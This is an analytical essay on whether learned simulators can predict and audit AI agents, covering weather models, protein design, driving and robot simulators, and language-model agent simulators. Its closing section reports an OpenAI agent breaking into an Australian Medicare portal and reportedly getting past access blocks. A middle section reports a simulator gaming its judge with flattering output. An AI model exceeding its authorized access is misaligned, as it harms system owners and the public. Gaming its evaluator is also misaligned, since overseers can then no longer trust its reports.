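AIFS also has no input for actions, so it isn't a world model in the narrow sense. It can't predict the effect of seeding a cloud, for example. Weather is therefore the best case for learned simulators partly because forecasting it doesn't require predicting the effects of actions, which is the hardest thing an auditor has to ask about.

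### Storms missing from the training data

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests how a learned simulator handles an event stronger than any in its training data. The team trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on data without tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. Other versions left out those storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The team then tested every version on real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

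The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It had learned from many weaker cyclones but did not extrapolate to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean did better and showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the problem didn't show up in the usual scores. This is partly because tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors tripled there and stayed the same everywhere else, its average error would rise by 1%.

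Many researchers concluded from results like this that AI weather models generally fail on extremes. In the first global assessment of AI forecasts of record-breaking weather, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models did better. Two papers from October 2026 dispute the general conclusion. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on record heat over land, in every region and at every lead time they considered. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

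Wessel and colleagues attribute the earlier results largely to comparing single forecasts that have different targets. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 38°C or 44°C, with equal probability, and the record is 42°C. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 41°C, and so will never forecast a new record. A single physics-based forecast follows one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 44°C. An AI ensemble can give the right odds by predicting 44°C in half of its forecasts.

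Ensembles also help AI models forecast where cyclones go, but not how strong their winds get. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on storms with hurricane-force winds. Google DeepMind's FGN gave better location forecasts than the IFS for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, and its older GenCast did so for 78%. Both underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the IFS stayed within 10% of the reference.

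A likely cause of the weak winds is that both models first trained on a historical archive that underestimates cyclone winds. The bias remained after further training on better data. Chalumeau and colleagues did find that the models had learned roughly how wind and pressure are related in a storm. Knowing where a storm will land is very valuable for an evacuation, but a forecast that underestimates its strength could persuade people to stay.

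The newer results don't overturn Sun and colleagues' experiment, because FGN and GenCast had strong cyclones in their training data. Record heat may also be an easier test than it seems. Seville has had days hotter than Paris's record, so a network that can apply what it learned in one place to another may not have to extrapolate far to forecast a new Paris record. FourCastNet's partial success across oceans also suggests that such transfer is possible. Learned simulators seem most likely to fail on events with no close counterpart in their training data, and daily verification can't test them on such events in advance.

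### GPT-6 proteins in the laboratory

AlphaFold 3 and AIFS make predictions, and people act on them. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, comes closer to being an agent in protein design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the model had designed new proteins using reasoning and code, and gave laboratory evidence that some bound their targets.

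In the main experiment, the model was asked to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. In one case, it proposed ways in which the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. It did not use a specialised biology model to design the shapes, but such models handled much of the rest, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*. SolubleMPNN chose the amino-acid sequences, and two structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 of the proteins.

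Thirty-five of them, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding. All five targets had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two experiments used partly different targets, so the comparison is only rough.

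GPT-6.2 did better when it started from something that already existed. When it was given a known structure and asked for a new sequence, 85% of the proteins it designed for one target bound to it, as did 62% of those designed for another. In one test, 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments bound.

This agent had not outpaced the available models. OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised model ESMFold2 scored 0.93. The team relied on ESMFold2 to choose among the designs. On a separate test of fitting small molecules into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% against 50% for a specialised program, but OpenAI cautions that some of its benchmark scores may reflect memorised structures.

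Laboratory tests showed which of the 322 proteins bound, which neither the agent nor the predictors could determine. All 322 had passed the filters, but 287 showed no evidence of binding, so a company that trusted the filters alone would have been wrong about nine times in ten. The filters may still have helped a great deal, since the hit rate without them could have been much lower. But their training set consisted of molecules that do bind, which is the weakness that the altered binding sites exposed.

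Testing the designs was also safe, because a protein that fails to bind in a test tube harms nobody. A hospital can't let a robot try 322 ways of opening a door to find the 35 that work, because a failed attempt could hurt someone. Onava's test covered only binding. Faisal notes that the paper gives no figures for binding strength, potency or toxicity, so a protein that bound its target but damaged the liver would have counted as a success.

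## Robots and driverless cars: testing policies inside learned simulators

A failed test of a robot or a car could hurt someone, so companies run new policies in a simulator first. Engineers traditionally built simulators by hand, from equations of motion and models of every object. Newer simulators are video models that learn from recordings to predict what a camera will see after each action. If these simulators are accurate, they are strong evidence against the claim that agents will outpace our models, because people can query them before an agent acts in the real world.

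### How a driving policy runs inside a video model

An *action-conditioned* video model must continue a clip in a way that fits a given action, such as braking or turning left, whereas an ordinary video model can continue it in any plausible way.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a learned simulator that NVIDIA built for driving. The team further trained a general video model on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. They added noise to recorded frames, and the network learned to remove it using the preceding frames, a text description of the weather and light, and a simple drawing of the scene. The drawing shows lane lines, signs and a box for each road user, as seen from the car. If the car turns left, the drawing changes, and so do the generated images.

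A test then runs in a loop:

1. The policy receives the latest camera images and outputs a path for the car.
2. AlpaSim, a conventional simulation program, moves the car along that path, moves the other road users and updates the drawing.
3. OmniDreams turns the drawing into camera images for the next fraction of a second.
4. The policy receives these images and chooses again.

OmniDreams is therefore only part of a world model. It predicts what the camera would see, while other software determines where everyone goes. A simulated driver brakes to let the car in only if AlpaSim's traffic software or a recorded path makes it brake, even when a real driver would have done so.

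Errors can also build up, because each batch of images depends on the previous one. NVIDIA reduced this problem by training the network on its own output. Even so, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video rises from 96 in the first five seconds of a run to 268 between seconds 15 and 20.

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, announced its own World Model in February 2026. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, which Waymo trained further to produce lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, and can use text instructions to change the weather. They can also replay a real drive and ask whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.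 An auditor needs answers to questions like this, which a weather forecasting network can't provide.

### What NVIDIA measured and what Waymo showed

The evidence in Waymo's announcement is a set of demonstrations. Because Genie 3 learned from a very wide range of videos, the World Model can show scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. But a convincing video of a lion doesn't establish that a real lion would move that way or produce the simulated lidar readings, and there is very little real footage of such encounters to compare it with.

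NVIDIA measured how well its simulator, OmniDreams, ranks driving policies. The team ran four policies through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in 3D. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators by their rate of collisions and road departures. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a match by luck is unlikely. However, three of the four were the same policy with four, two and one camera, and most people would have guessed their order.

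*NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls the result direct evidence that the simulator is a faithful proxy for the real world. This overstates the result, because the comparison was with another simulator, NuRec. The test also counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of the original car's path, where NuRec is most reliable, so it tells us little about a policy that swerves. Farther from that path, OmniDreams produced more realistic video than NuRec, but realistic video can still show the wrong outcome. For weather changes and strange obstacles, NVIDIA gives only example images.

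The policy that came first in both simulators was built from OmniDreams. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a simulator's value as evidence depends partly on how independent it is of the system it tests. If OmniDreams had failed to learn about some kind of obstacle, a policy built from it might have the same gap, and the simulation would not reveal it. The policy also came first in NuRec, which is some reassurance.

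### Gemini Robotics policies in a video model

Robot arms allow a more direct test, since a laboratory can run the same policy in the simulator and on a real robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test at Google DeepMind, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. The policies learned by imitating recordings of people remotely operating two-armed robots. They turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without using a world model.

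The team trained the video model Veo 2 to predict what four cameras would see if the robot's arms moved in a given way. They then compared simulated and real results on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates were correlated with the real ones but too low.

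The team also tested changes that the policies had not trained on, by editing the first image and then recreating the edited scene in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that an extra toy on the table would reduce the best policy's performance least, followed by a coloured cloth in the background and then an unfamiliar object to pick up. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but that figure comes from only a handful of conditions.

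The simulator had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one run, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and the team considers keeping runs consistent for a minute or more an unsolved problem.

Several groups reported similar comparisons in 2026. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its simulator on a robot's unsupervised play. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, recreated a public leaderboard of real robot trials, using about 100 hours on a single advanced chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used policies from the same leaderboard:

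| Study | Policies | Runs | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | 18 | 20 real and 50 simulated per policy | 0.88 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated in total | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 matched sessions per policy | 0.983 |

The last study gave its simulator the actions each policy had taken, so the policies never had to react to generated images. That makes the task easier than a full test.

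A simulator's success rates can also be far off even when they correlate highly with real ones. Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 60% and 90% of the time in reality, but 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in a simulator. The correlation is 1, yet the worst policy looks more than twice as good as it is. Simulators also err in different directions. Veo's success rates were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly inflated scores, and both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy. A developer therefore needs real trials to learn how to correct a particular simulator.

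### Simulated successes that fail in reality

Robot recordings mostly show people completing tasks, so a video model trained on them learns from few failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's predictions. They altered the robot's actions in successful recordings, for example by making it grip too weakly or let go too early, then carried out the altered actions to find out which ones failed.

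One of the models they tested, Cosmos Policy, controls a robot and also predicts future images and a score for how well the task will go. On one set of tasks, 484 attempts failed, and the team counted the model's scores for 79% of them as predictions of success. Over four sets of tasks, its scores distinguished successes from failures about as well as chance. When Cosmos Policy chose the robot's actions itself, it completed 98.65% of the tasks. The agent was far better at acting than its world model was at predicting the results, at least for actions that the agent would rarely choose. These tests used a conventional simulator in place of the real world.

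Training on the altered actions cut the share of failures rated as successes to 30%, although the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. With a different video model and a real robot arm, 90% of failures looked like successes after extra training on successes alone, compared with 33% after training on the altered actions. Near-copies of successful runs were much more useful than an equal number of new failures by the robot's own policy, probably because they isolate the effect of the changed action. The method didn't work on one set of longer tasks, where the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but also rated 99% of successes as failures.

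*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. Using a conventional simulator as the reference, it found 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply. Seven learned simulators then predicted the change for each pair, and 95% of the 420 predictions underestimated the drop. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the learned simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

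The simulators also often showed policies failing at the wrong step. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In one simulator, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that simulator would have worked on how the policy places the block instead of how it grasps it.

The best of the seven simulators had a correlation of only 0.6 with the reference success rates, much lower than the figures in the earlier table. Chance explains little of the shortfall, because when Zhang and colleagues repeated the reference runs, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94. It may still explain part of it, since they compared policies within each task, where there are fewer runs to average out errors.

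### Robots that plan with a learned model

Simulators like these help people check a policy, but a robot can also use a learned model to choose its own actions, as with Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025). Assran and colleagues first trained a network on more than a million hours of video to fill in hidden parts of each clip. The network predicts lists of numbers that summarise the images, instead of the images themselves. The team then used 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm to train a second network to predict how these numbers change after each movement.

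To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the desired result. The robot considers many possible sequences of actions and looks for the one that minimises

$$\big\lVert \hat z(a_1,\dots,a_T)-z_{\text{goal}}\big\rVert_1$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted summary after actions $a_1$ to $a_T$, $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the summary of the goal picture, and the bars add up the differences between the two lists. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

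In two laboratories that were new to it, the robot picked up and moved a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and has no world model, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generated full video. Skipping the video saves time but makes the model harder to audit, as with the Atari agent JEDI, because people can't watch its predictions.

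Robot policies without an explicit world model have since become much more capable. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips but was still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. In November 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced a successor aimed at better dexterity, reliability and safety. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of its gains over an earlier model:

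| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success, while a second model kept track of the overall task. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts. If the figure is per bracket, the robot gets one in 25 wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for sorting brackets but not for sorting medicines.

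V-JEPA 2 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 used different robots and tasks, so these figures don't show which approach is better. NVIDIA's driving experiment is closer to a fair comparison. The policy built from OmniDreams collided in 4.2% of simulated scenes, compared with 6.9% for a conventional policy about five times its size. When it drives, it outputs a path without generating any video, as a policy without a world model would, but it acquired much of its knowledge by learning to predict video. Modelling produced the better agent here, which weakens the argument that agents will get ahead because their developers can skip it.

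When a robot that plans with a model fails, the model may have been wrong or the planner may have used it badly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that in some cases no number of failure records is enough to determine which happened. The answer may depend on what would have happened after an action the robot never tried, in which case someone has to test that action.

### Why an imperfect simulator can pick the wrong policy

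*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by reversed rankings. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in reality, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total it can expect in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

Suppose policy A actually succeeds 90% of the time and policy B 88%. A simulator estimates A correctly but overestimates B by 5 percentage points, at 93%. A developer who relies on these estimates will release B and get two more failures in every 100 attempts. Running the simulator a million times won't help, because that only makes the 93% estimate more precise. If the simulator had overestimated both policies by 5 points, the developer would have chosen A. In this example, the simulator ranks the policies correctly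 only if it overestimates B by less than 2 points more than it overestimates A.

The paper proves that some such reversal is unavoidable when developers can adjust a policy by tiny amounts in every direction. The only exceptions are when the policies rank in exactly the same order in the simulator as in reality, and when all policies score the same in either the simulator or reality.

For example, a robot might have one setting for speed and another for caution. In reality, a small unit of either adds one point to its score. In the simulator, a unit of speed also adds one point, but a unit of caution adds only 0.9. If a developer raises caution by 1 unit and lowers speed by 0.95, the real score rises by 0.05 and the simulated score falls by 0.05, so the original and adjusted policies are a reversed pair. Such an adjustment exists wherever the best direction for improvement differs between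 the simulator and reality. If the direction is the same everywhere, every pair of policies ranks the same way in both. The result still holds among policies that are close to optimal, so better training doesn't avoid the problem.

The theorem doesn't tell us how large the reversals are, and many will be too small to matter. The paper therefore gives a relaxed guarantee, which rules out cases where reality favours one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. In the example, the real gap is only 0.02, so the simulator passes for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 or more. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the guarantee holds for every set of policies if the planning horizon is no longer than

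$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the simulator's largest error in the probability of any outcome of a single step, over all states and actions. The planning horizon is roughly the number of steps whose rewards still count.

If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the developer can accept reversals worth up to one step's full reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), the safe horizon is 11 steps. For a car that makes two decisions a second, that is less than six seconds. A simulator ten times as accurate extends it only to about 33 steps, or 16 seconds. The formula can't be improved without further assumptions.

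In practice, nobody can measure $\delta$ for a video model on the open road, because $\delta$ depends on the model's worst error in any situation. A simulator that is excellent on ordinary streets but wrong about one rare situation has a large $\delta$ and a very short safe horizon. The theorems also apply only when the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can observe them fully. The formula is more useful as an explanation of why long simulated runs are risky than as a regulatory test.

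Searching for good policies makes the danger worse. Suppose a developer tries 100 policies that all succeed 90% of the time in the real world, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The policy with the highest simulated score will typically appear to succeed about 97.5% of the time, because the developer has mostly selected for the simulator's mistakes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns of a related problem in the studies of robot rankings, where a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

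### Is a good ranking enough?

Developers can reply that a simulator only has to rank policies well on the cases that matter. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) puts agreement with real outcomes ahead of realistic video as the main goal for such simulators. The high correlations in the robot studies support this reply when the tasks are ordinary and the policies clearly differ in quality. A team that can discard the worst six of its eight policies without running them on a robot saves a lot of work, even if the simulator can't tell which of the remaining two is better.

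The studies can't show that simulators distinguish between policies with similar success rates, because they included too few real trials. In 20 trials, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time will typically score about 7 percentage points too high or too low. To tell a 90% policy from an 88% one with reasonable confidence, a laboratory needs about 2,000 real runs of each.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a sensible rule for close cases, which is to follow the model's advice only if the predicted gain exceeds a proven limit on the relevant error. In the example, the simulator predicts that B is 3 points better. If its error on the comparison could be as large as 5 points, the developer should keep A and run real tests. The rule worked well in software tasks where language models had to call the right tools. With one small model, success averaged 63% without a world model's advice, 51% when the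 agent always followed the advice, and 92% with the rule. For robots, a trustworthy limit on the error is difficult to get.

A hospital also can't tell from a ranking whether the best available robot is safe enough to use. It needs an estimate of how often the robot will hurt someone, and the robot simulators are least reliable when things go wrong.

Learned simulators can still be useful for finding specific dangers. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and ran their best policy in the resulting scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper into a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

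This is the best evidence in favour of learned simulators, because people caught a dangerous action before it could hurt anyone. The simulator's average accuracy hardly matters for this purpose. A false alarm means one extra test with props, but a missed danger is much more serious. We can't tell from a list of successful finds how many dangers the simulator missed.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

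US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of those passes came after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but its cars passed more stopped buses in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

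The NTSB's preliminary report describes a case in which the driving software prompted a remote worker to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. A simulation that tested only the driving policy would have missed this, because the remote worker is also part of the car's environment.

Waymo's cars had already driven billions of miles in simulation. The examples in Waymo's announcement two months after the recall include an elephant and a street full of floating furniture, but no stopped school bus. These are showpieces, so they don't establish what the company had tested earlier, and neither do the investigators' early findings. But assuming Waymo tested the failed update in simulation and wouldn't have released it knowing that it didn't work, either the tests left out the relevant scenes or the simulated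 cars stopped where real ones didn't.

The case supports the worry that capable agents can be hard to correct, but it is weaker evidence that the world was too hard to model. "Stop for a school bus with flashing lights" is a rule about what the car does, so an inspector can check it with a real bus on a closed track, without predicting how children behave. The GPT-4o update was similar in that OpenAI could have tested for a known risk.

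People outside the company also did much of the checking. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded the passes, while only Waymo could run its simulator. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school until it fixed the problem. Waymo declined, although this would have protected the children without anyone having to predict what the software would do.

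## Language-model agents on computers and the internet

Some agents act only through software. A language-model agent receives a task in words, such as "find out what Australia spends on medicines", and carries it out by running commands, calling other programs and opening web pages. Its environment is all the computers it can reach and the people who run and use them.

Companies train these agents in two main phases. In the first, a network learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including manuals, bug reports and records of what computers printed when people typed commands. This teaches it a great deal about how software behaves. In the second phase, the agent attempts tasks and learns by trial and error. For example, it might try to repair a program eight times, scoring 1 if the repair passes the program's tests and 0 if it fails. If two repairs pass, the average score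 is 0.25. A common method then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

The second phase is model-free, because it rewards success without building or consulting an explicit model of the software. But the agent starts this phase with a large implicit world model from the first, unlike the Q-learning robot, which started with all its numbers at 0.

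Some of that model is readable, because these agents often write down what they expect a command to do before they run it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) checked such predictions in a language model from Alibaba's Qwen team that had no special training in predicting environments. On a set of command-line tasks, 69.9% of its written predictions were correct. This excludes steps where the language model wrote no prediction.

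### A simulator for seven kinds of software

Research on language-model agents has concentrated almost entirely on the policy, as Zuo and colleagues point out. To fill the gap, they trained two language models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, to stand in for the computer. Given a session so far, the simulator writes what the real software would return next:

$$\hat o_{t+1}=f_\theta(c,\;o_{\le t},\;a_{\le t})$$

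Here $c$ describes the environment, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the software has returned, and $a_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has done, including its latest action.

In one test, an agent requested data from a web server on its own machine and passed the output to a formatting program. The server had never started because software it needed was missing, so the request failed without a message. The formatting program received no input and reported an error. The simulator worked through these steps and predicted the error.

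The team collected more than ten million recorded interactions from machines it ran itself, from public recordings and from its earlier agents. Training had three stages:

1. The models learned to predict the responses in the recordings. They also trained on texts about law, medicine, finance, cybersecurity and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software, for example, takes some medical knowledge.
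2. About 7,000 worked examples taught them to reason step by step before predicting.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples rewarded good predictions. Most of the reward came from a language model acting as judge, and the rest from programs that check for a definite right answer.

The third stage had a problem like the one Meta and OpenAI had with their chatbots. The simulator learned to add praise to its predicted output, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded with every field correct, because the judge scored such output higher. The team reduced the problem by using the checking programs and having the judge require an exact match when only one output could be correct.

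### How close the predictions come

To measure fidelity, Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 prediction tasks. The tasks come from sessions in which five strong AI models worked on nine existing benchmarks, so the real responses are known. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The average rating is then rescaled to a score out of 100.

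The judge requires exact output only where the simulator had the information to produce it. If the agent opens a file it wrote earlier in the session, the contents must match exactly, but a file that existed before the session can have any plausible contents. Times and process numbers only need to have the right format and fall within a sensible range.

| Domain | Larger Qwen-AgentWorld model | Best model from outside the project |
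|---|---|---|
| Calling other programs | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Web search | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Command line | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Software engineering | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Android phones | about 60 | 61.7 |
| Web browsing | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Desktop computers | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| All seven | 58.7 | 58.3 |

The special training raised the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model's overall score from 54.7 to 58.7, but GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored within half a point of that. On a separate set of tests with definite right answers, GPT-5.4 came first with 72.9%, and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model came fourth with 67.1%. General-purpose models that make strong agents are therefore also good simulators, which fits the theorem's conclusion that general agents contain world models.

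Web search was by far the weakest domain. Its best score was little more than half the best score for software engineering, because web pages change constantly and the simulator has no access to their current content. All three judges also rated factual accuracy the lowest of the five qualities.

The tests with definite answers exposed two more weaknesses. When a response depended on something that had changed earlier in the session, such as a file the agent had edited, the larger model was right only 51% of the time on the command line and 57% in software engineering. When an action should have failed, it returned a suitable error 78% of the time on the command line and 63% in software engineering. Like the robot simulators, it sometimes showed an action succeeding when the real one would fail.

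AgentWorldBench also gives the simulator the true history before each prediction, so its scores don't measure how fast errors build up when the simulator continues from its own output. An auditor would need the simulator to do this to predict how a long task will end.

### Training agents in invented worlds

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that an agent trained in simulation did better than one trained in the real environment. Both started from the same 35-billion-parameter model, but one practised with a live search engine and the other with the simulator. The test, WideSearch, requires an agent to collect facts from the real web into a table and penalises both wrong and missing entries. The untrained agent scored 34.0. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained on the live search engine reached 45.6 and the one trained in simulation reached 50.3.

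The simulator, however, was based on about 1,000 fictional worlds rather than the real web. The team had built the worlds around databases of invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to mistake what it reads in training for facts about the real world.

The team also told the simulator to keep full answers out of the search summaries, so the agent had to open pages to find them. By the end of training it opened about 4 pages per task, up from 2.5. The agent that trained on the live web opened fewer over time, ending at about 1.5, because real summaries often contain enough information to work with. The simulation was therefore better practice partly because the team had made it less realistic, and the result is not evidence that anyone can predict what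 the real web will return. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and a short stretch of training.

Without such steering, simulated practice did little. On tasks that involve calling other programs, the score on one benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5, and the score on another rose from 21.5 to 24.6. The scores reached 36.1 and 33.8 when the team gave the simulator a summary of each environment's hidden state, such as the contents of its databases, and told it which errors to inject. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the simulator needs a detailed starting state. Someone has to supply that information, as with the two wind farms.

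In another experiment, the team trained the agent itself to predict what software returns, without any practice at carrying out tasks. The agent became better at tasks anyway, as NVIDIA's driving policy did after learning to predict its environment. The agent's score on a command-line benchmark rose from 33.3 to 39.6, and the share of its written predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent expected that changing the delivery route would fix this, and it ran out of time trying variations. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it changed the list of accepted addresses and solved the task.

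### How fast agents learn an unfamiliar environment

An agent on the internet often encounters software it has never used. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how quickly AI systems learn to handle something new. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no explanation of the controls, the rules or the aim, so they have to work these out for themselves. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

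The score compares the number of moves an AI system makes with the number people need the first time they play the same game. Thinking between moves doesn't count toward the total. A system therefore scores well if it works out the rules after a few moves and plans ahead, and badly if it presses keys at random.

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI systems scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in a second Mowshowitz article. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a smaller company, Tufa Labs, won the benchmark's own competition with 72.56%,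 using an open-source system that runs offline.

A setup is the software around the model, which controls things like what the model can remember from one move to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Its predecessor gained even more from that setup, rising from 62.7% to 99.9%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. An auditor who tests a model in one setup may therefore badly underestimate the agent a company builds from it.

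This rapid progress supports the claim that agents will outpace our ability to model the world. If an agent can master unfamiliar software in a few dozen moves, people can't count on having time to model each new environment before the agent is competent in it. The standard setup helps somewhat by letting the agent carry forward notes it chooses. People can read those notes as a rough model of the environment, though the agent may also rely on things it didn't write down.

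The ARC-AGI-3 games are much easier to model than the internet, though. Each one is a short program, so its designers had a complete written model before any agent played it. The rules never change, and nothing happens until the player moves. On the internet, other people and programs keep changing things while the agent thinks, and the agent can type anything instead of choosing among a few keys. Many actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Trying an unexplained button to see what it does is a good strategy in the games, where it wastes at most a few moves, but on somebody else's server it may be a break-in.

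### The breach of a Medicare data portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

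The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. According to the AI Incident Database, it also reportedly got past repeated access blocks. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details.

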